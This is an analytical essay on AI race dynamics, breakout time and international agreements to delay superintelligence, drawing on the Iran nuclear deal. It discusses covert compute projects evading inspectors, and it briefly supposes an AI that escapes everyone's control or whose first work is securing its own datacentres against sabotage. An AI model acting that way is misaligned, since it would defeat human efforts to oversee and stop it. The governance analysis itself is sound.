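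If gw is right, the rate may fall again, and we can infer little about recursion from the break. The break would still matter to a rival estimating warning time, because anyone who extrapolated the 2022–2025 trend would have been badly wrong within months. The data cannot show how much time is left, since nobody knows what loss corresponds to superintelligence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the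 analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The doubling could also be a one-time benefit from reinforcement learning that reached Anthropic later than OpenAI, with no growing feedback from AI research assistants. nostalgebraist (2024), in the ongoing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that each company sped up once: OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. METR's attribution deserves some weight because its team had seen internal evidence that outsiders have not, but the two explanations lead to very different predictions for 2027.

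Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures. The fourth, based on a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Even a rival that measured a doubling of the pace perfectly could not tell how much longer the sprint would take, because it would not know how far the pace would eventually rise. In the illustration above, the pace doubles with 21 months left if it will eventually rise tenfold, and with 13 months left if it will rise a hundredfold.

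Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research vary too. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple model that put 99% automation at around 2032. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November, Benjamin Todd had extrapolated Anthropic's internal data to near full automation by the end of 2027. These are estimates of when a recursion could begin, and they give little indication of how long it would last. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wondering what would happen if AI did a decade's worth of research "in a year, or a month". Rivals might have time to respond within a year, but probably not within a month unless they had prepared and agreed on a response in advance.

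Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that current evaluations capture the relevant ability, because most use tasks whose results are easy to check. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they first tested frontier agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If the gap persists, recursive self-improvement is further away than benchmarks suggest. The gap could also close suddenly, and a government tracking benchmarks might not notice.

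### What rivals could see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in the AI Frontiers essay on observability that governments are likely to watch the wrong things. Satellites and trade records can reveal chips and datacentres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending much less than American companies had on comparable models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

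DeepSeek is good evidence that intelligence agencies can miss an algorithmic advance. It is weaker evidence that they would miss a sprint, because DeepSeek was catching up with the leaders and didn't need the enormous computing resources that recursive self-improvement would probably use. Arnold's point is a stronger objection to estimates of how long a sprint has left, because two projects with identical datacentres could be years apart if one had a much better algorithm.

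If China bought chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a sprint and attack an ordinary commercial project. If the United States missed a real sprint, it might never get another chance to respond. Arnold, like Mazarr, fears that each side would feel pressure to strike first because it knows the other faces the same choice.

The United States and China are also not equally easy to monitor. Chinese intelligence has to watch at least a dozen American companies working on frontier models, but those companies have poor security. Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate, although many publish their models. A state could also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced.

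Recent reporting supports the worry about hidden progress. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, describes internal models far more powerful than anything the two companies have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, but employees are debating whether to keep future models internal. If companies did that, foreign governments would lose one of their simplest ways to track progress, which is to test released products.

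The article is also evidence that these companies keep secrets badly. If two dozen people will describe the strongest models to a journalist, a capable intelligence service can probably learn more. A state that began a deliberate sprint would presumably try to stop such leaks, but the sudden silence might itself make rivals suspicious.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much can remain uncertain even with access that no rival government could expect. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report was less certain, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

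METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written the threshold and invited METR in, yet the two still couldn't settle whether the models had crossed it. Rival governments relying on espionage would find it harder to judge whether a threshold had been crossed, especially if the answer might lead to sabotage.

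Delaney is more optimistic about detection. His review considers different speeds of takeoff, the rapid rise in capability that a recursion would cause. If takeoff were very fast, China might not see it coming. If it were very slow, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage, and China would have less reason to attack. A takeoff between these extremes, lasting months to years, would probably give China time to notice and respond. Delaney thinks a sudden jump is possible but would be surprising, given how steady progress has been. The break in OpenAI's loss record makes the assumption of steady progress less safe than it was when he wrote, whether or not AI caused the break.

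Delaney also thinks Chinese leaders might have accurate information about a sprint and fail to grasp what it meant, because influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Overall, he gives about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that someone can expect rivals to have time and still think MAIM will probably fail.

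### Whether there is a finish line

The calculation assumes that a sprint ends when a state has superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to question this. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI might find drugs much faster, but the drugs would still need years of clinical trials.

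This argument concerns society as a whole, and it applies unevenly to military power. A new submarine or missile defence has to be designed, built in factories and tested, and then crews have to learn to use it. In an emergency, armed forces could skip some of the civilian rules but not the manufacturing. Cyberweapons need much less of this, so a sprint could bring an advantage soonest in cyberwarfare.

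One argument Delaney collects is that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. Governments can protect their command systems from cyberattack by keeping them disconnected from outside networks. An attempt to disable every launcher at once, perhaps with swarms of tiny drones, would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads might survive. If deterrence held, a state could win the race to superintelligence and still be unable to dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Countries without nuclear weapons would lack this protection, and a nuclear arsenal can't deter an AI that has escaped everyone's control.

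Iran's nuclear programme had a similar gap between having enough fissile material for a bomb and having a usable weapon, and negotiators still concentrated on the material. If a state developed superintelligence, its rivals might have months or years before it could field decisive new weapons. But they could lose the ability to stop it much sooner if the AI's first useful work was to secure its own datacentres against sabotage.

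## Proposals to keep every country a set time away from superintelligence

Rivals might not have time to stop a sprint to superintelligence, so governments could agree to limits that make one take longer. The Iran deal lengthened Iran's breakout time by limiting its centrifuges and uranium. Several proposals would apply the same approach to AI in every country. They differ mainly in whether they restrict computing power, existing models or research.

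Barnett and Scher (2025) ask how long a country would need, from different starting points, to make its own AI chips, build a datacentre or reach a given level of capability. Anyone designing such an agreement has to answer this question, which is among about 400 research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both work at MIRI, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development. An agreement can change the starting point. A country without chips would first have to make or smuggle them. A country that had deleted its best models would have to train replacements, and if its rivals had kept their algorithms secret, it would have to rediscover those algorithms too.

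### Limits on chips, training and research

Six months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic of training) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Many existing models took more computation to train than the ban would allow. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) outside a monitored facility. Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory onward.

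The chip limit is low enough to support the training limits. If an H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24.

Breakout time depends heavily on how many chips inspectors miss. One member of MIRI's team guesses that they would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. A run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit, would take more than six years with the smaller number of chips and 46 days with the larger. Nobody knows whether such a run would produce anything dangerous.

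Better algorithms would shorten the time to superintelligence even if nobody hid any chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do training that takes 432 today. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or more efficient.

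That ban would be harder to verify. MIRI's team cites early evidence that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent advances with less computing power than 16 H100s. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and checks that monitored training runs used only approved methods. Verification may be feasible if a few hundred people are responsible for most progress, but it would be much harder if AIs could do the research.

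Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement might leave breakout time too short. The chips would still exist, so a country that openly broke the agreement could start training at once. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and relies on verification and governments' willingness to act. It also assumes that existing models cannot do much of the work of AI research. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic makes that assumption less safe than it was in 2025.

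### Choosing the interval first

A proposal from September 2026, written ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, adapts the JCPOA more directly. It would set a breakout time and derive the limits on AI from it. The highest permitted capability would depend on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from there to dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack. An agreement could therefore forbid a harmless model if a team could get from it to dangerous AI in less than the breakout time.

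The author wants an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, so that the true figure is at least one year even if the estimate is too high. The author prefers this to aiming for one year and getting four months.

The invented model of accelerating research in the previous section supports this reasoning. If the pace of research rises tenfold by the end of development, an agreement meant to keep countries three years from superintelligence has to stop development when 10% of the work is done. If negotiators assume that tenfold rise but the pace would actually rise a hundredfold, stopping at that point leaves 16 months instead of three years. If they had aimed for one year, the same mistake would leave 11 weeks.

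Negotiators could also allow more chips in exchange for a limit to weaker models. In the author's example, a pause that allows OpenAI's GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that allows Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. The JCPOA's negotiators made a similar trade between centrifuges and stockpiled uranium. In the invented model, if chip limits halved the pace of research, development could continue until 35% of the work was done and still leave a breakout time of three years. But AI has no equivalent of the SWU, so negotiators would have to guess how many chips offset a given improvement in a model.

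The limits would also change. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the body overseeing the pause might order companies to delete the most capable permitted model and go back to the previous one. If someone released a powerful model to the public, the body would reduce the number of chips anyone could hold. These changes could keep countries the set time away from superintelligence, but companies and governments would have to keep giving up valuable assets based on uncertain estimates.

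In September the author thought that AI was one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, and so favoured deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deletion could not set AI capabilities back below those of the best open-weight model, because anyone can download such models and copies would survive any deletion order.

The author estimated that open-weight models were six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Adding that to the one to two years gives roughly 18 to 32 months, which may fall short of even the low end of the two-to-three-year target. Engineers would also remember how they had trained the deleted models and could probably rebuild them faster. But many companies catch up through distillation, training a model on a better model's outputs, and they would no longer have the better model to learn from. Chip limits would still have to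 provide much of the margin, and deletion would add less time with each new open-weight release.

### How much computing power could stay hidden

The most detailed estimates of a covert project (a secret AI programme run in breach of an agreement) come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. In this scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country puts its chips in datacentres that the other can audit, and the two jointly raise a shared limit on capabilities. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks people can slow the development of superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

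The Plan A scenario estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, uses 1.5%, slightly above that range. One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The median estimate during discussion of the plan was 1.5 million, before any allowance for the chance of detection.

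For comparison, the world in the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. Tom Davidson writes in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that, by the scenario's estimate, a tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table applies that rule in reverse to show how long a covert project would take to do what the other 100 million chips could do in a year.

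| Share of computing power hidden | H100-equivalents | Time to do one year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 77 years |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 41 years |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 19 years |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 12 years |

The scenario is less optimistic than the second row. Its pause begins about a year short of superintelligence, and the covert project appears to finish around 2044, some 14 years later. One likely reason is that a covert project could use other people's research. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the project obtained every advance, in less than five years its 500,000 chips could do as much as the original 100 million. Plan A therefore slows algorithmic progress and relies on adding chips, which don't leak to covert projects as algorithms do.

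Hidden chips would also wear out. One commenter on the plan thought most fail after about five years, although MIRI's team knows of no good estimate. If the commenter is right, a project lasting more than a decade would need a steady supply of replacements, and each delivery would be another chance to detect the project.

Past smuggling gives a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. It is also more than Plan A's covert project has, though only 0.33% of the 200 million chips in the scenario. Tighter monitoring would presumably catch more, but even for chips already smuggled, the highest estimate is more than five times the lowest. AI inspectors would therefore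 start with a large stock of chips that nobody had fully tracked, unlike inspectors in Iran, who could start by counting the centrifuges at declared plants.

### Computing power as latency

Plan A's reliance on chips creates a different problem, which Davidson calls "dry tinder". The plan pauses software progress around 2030 while the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A's own rule implies that an intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also immediately adopt algorithms that companies had published but were forbidden to use.

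In nuclear terms, this is latency, because countries would acquire most of what a sprint requires without deciding to sprint. The JCPOA would have had the same weakness if it had let Iran install a hundred times as many centrifuges, provided they made only reactor fuel. Plan A would make a secret breakout take more than a decade but could shorten an open one to days.

The proposed answer to this problem is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its datacentres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. If one country cheated, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's datacentres. The treaty would formalise MAIM, with each side agreeing in advance to remain vulnerable to the other.

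Davidson doubts that it would work quickly enough. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheating country might have copied its new models and algorithms elsewhere. That country might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend its datacentres.

He worries most that the other government would decide not to act. The fear of retaliation that discourages attacks under nuclear deterrence would here discourage enforcement, because if China destroyed American datacentres, the United States would destroy China's. To prevent a quick recovery, an attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. The exchange would also leave China relatively weaker. Under the plan, China would have about half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth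 as much if both lost everything except the chips in protected storage.

These objections are strong because they apply even if inspections work perfectly. Forethought proposes reversing the plan at first, by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies depended on. Davidson still isn't sure which approach is safer. Models that gain ability from more computing power may be easier to supervise, because they can be made to reason in readable text.

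The AI Futures Project takes this alternative seriously. In the discussion after its announcement, one contributor guessed that heavy restrictions on chips alone could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. The disadvantage is that a covert project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else had many. A critic of Plan A replied that such a project would still have to build robots, weapons and more chips to gain power, and that other countries would probably notice.

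### What Iran's record shows

According to the September proposal, the Iran deal broke down largely for political reasons that had little to do with its design. Much of the record supports this. While the limits were in force, Iran did not evade them with a secret bomb programme, and inspectors reported that it was complying. The United States nonetheless withdrew in May 2018, a little over two years after the limits took effect. Iran did not begin to exceed the limits until a year later. By June 2020 its breakout time had fallen to three to six months, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%.

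Stephen N R writes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. That is enough for nine bombs at 49 kg each, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has said it is enough for up to ten. Even the small plant that the Iran nuclear deal permitted could have finished enriching the uranium for all nine in about six weeks.

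The attack lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. It also left inspectors unable to monitor the programme. They had planned to visit a newly declared plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

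Further American and Israeli strikes began a wider war in late February 2026. In June, Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end it but left the nuclear programme to later talks, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). In August, experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought that Iran might still have its stock of 60% uranium. In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. No verified evidence shows that Iran has moved closer to a bomb while inspectors have been shut out. But outsiders don't know what survived the strikes, so they can no longer calculate Iran's breakout time with any confidence.

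The paper is right that the limits worked while both sides kept to them. It is less clear that the failure lay outside the mechanism, because a breakout time is useful only if governments act on the warning. Negotiators had worried about whether a year was enough time to respond, but six years passed between Iran's first breaches and the June 2025 strikes, so even three years would have been too short. The deal also did nothing to stop its most powerful member from leaving.

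The aftermath of the strikes also illustrates the risks of any AI agreement that relies on force. Bombing a datacentre would destroy its chips, but copies of the models might survive elsewhere, and the attacked country would have little reason to let inspectors back in.

### An agreement that binds its enforcers

The JCPOA imposed nuclear limits on one country without nuclear weapons, with six powers to enforce them. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would have to restrict themselves and police each other. This might make withdrawal less attractive. When the United States left the JCPOA, it faced no immediate threat from Iran, but leaving an AI agreement would free China to sprint.

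Keeping every country a set time away from superintelligence would not remove the temptation to cheat. Even if two governments agreed on a very low limit because they feared AI, each could still gain an advantage by secretly going slightly above it.

American arms control treaties with Moscow are a closer precedent than the JCPOA in one respect, because they bound the countries that enforced them. Astral Codex Ten notes that START and New START, which limited nuclear arsenals, lasted for decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026. That is much better than the JCPOA's record. But discovering a violation late was less dangerous under those treaties, because each side kept an arsenal that could deter the other.

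Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A third power would also make Plan A's system of hostage datacentres harder to run. If Europe reached the frontier and put some of its datacentres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither country could stop a European sprint by itself. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones it could reach, even though China might prefer to join Europe in the sprint.
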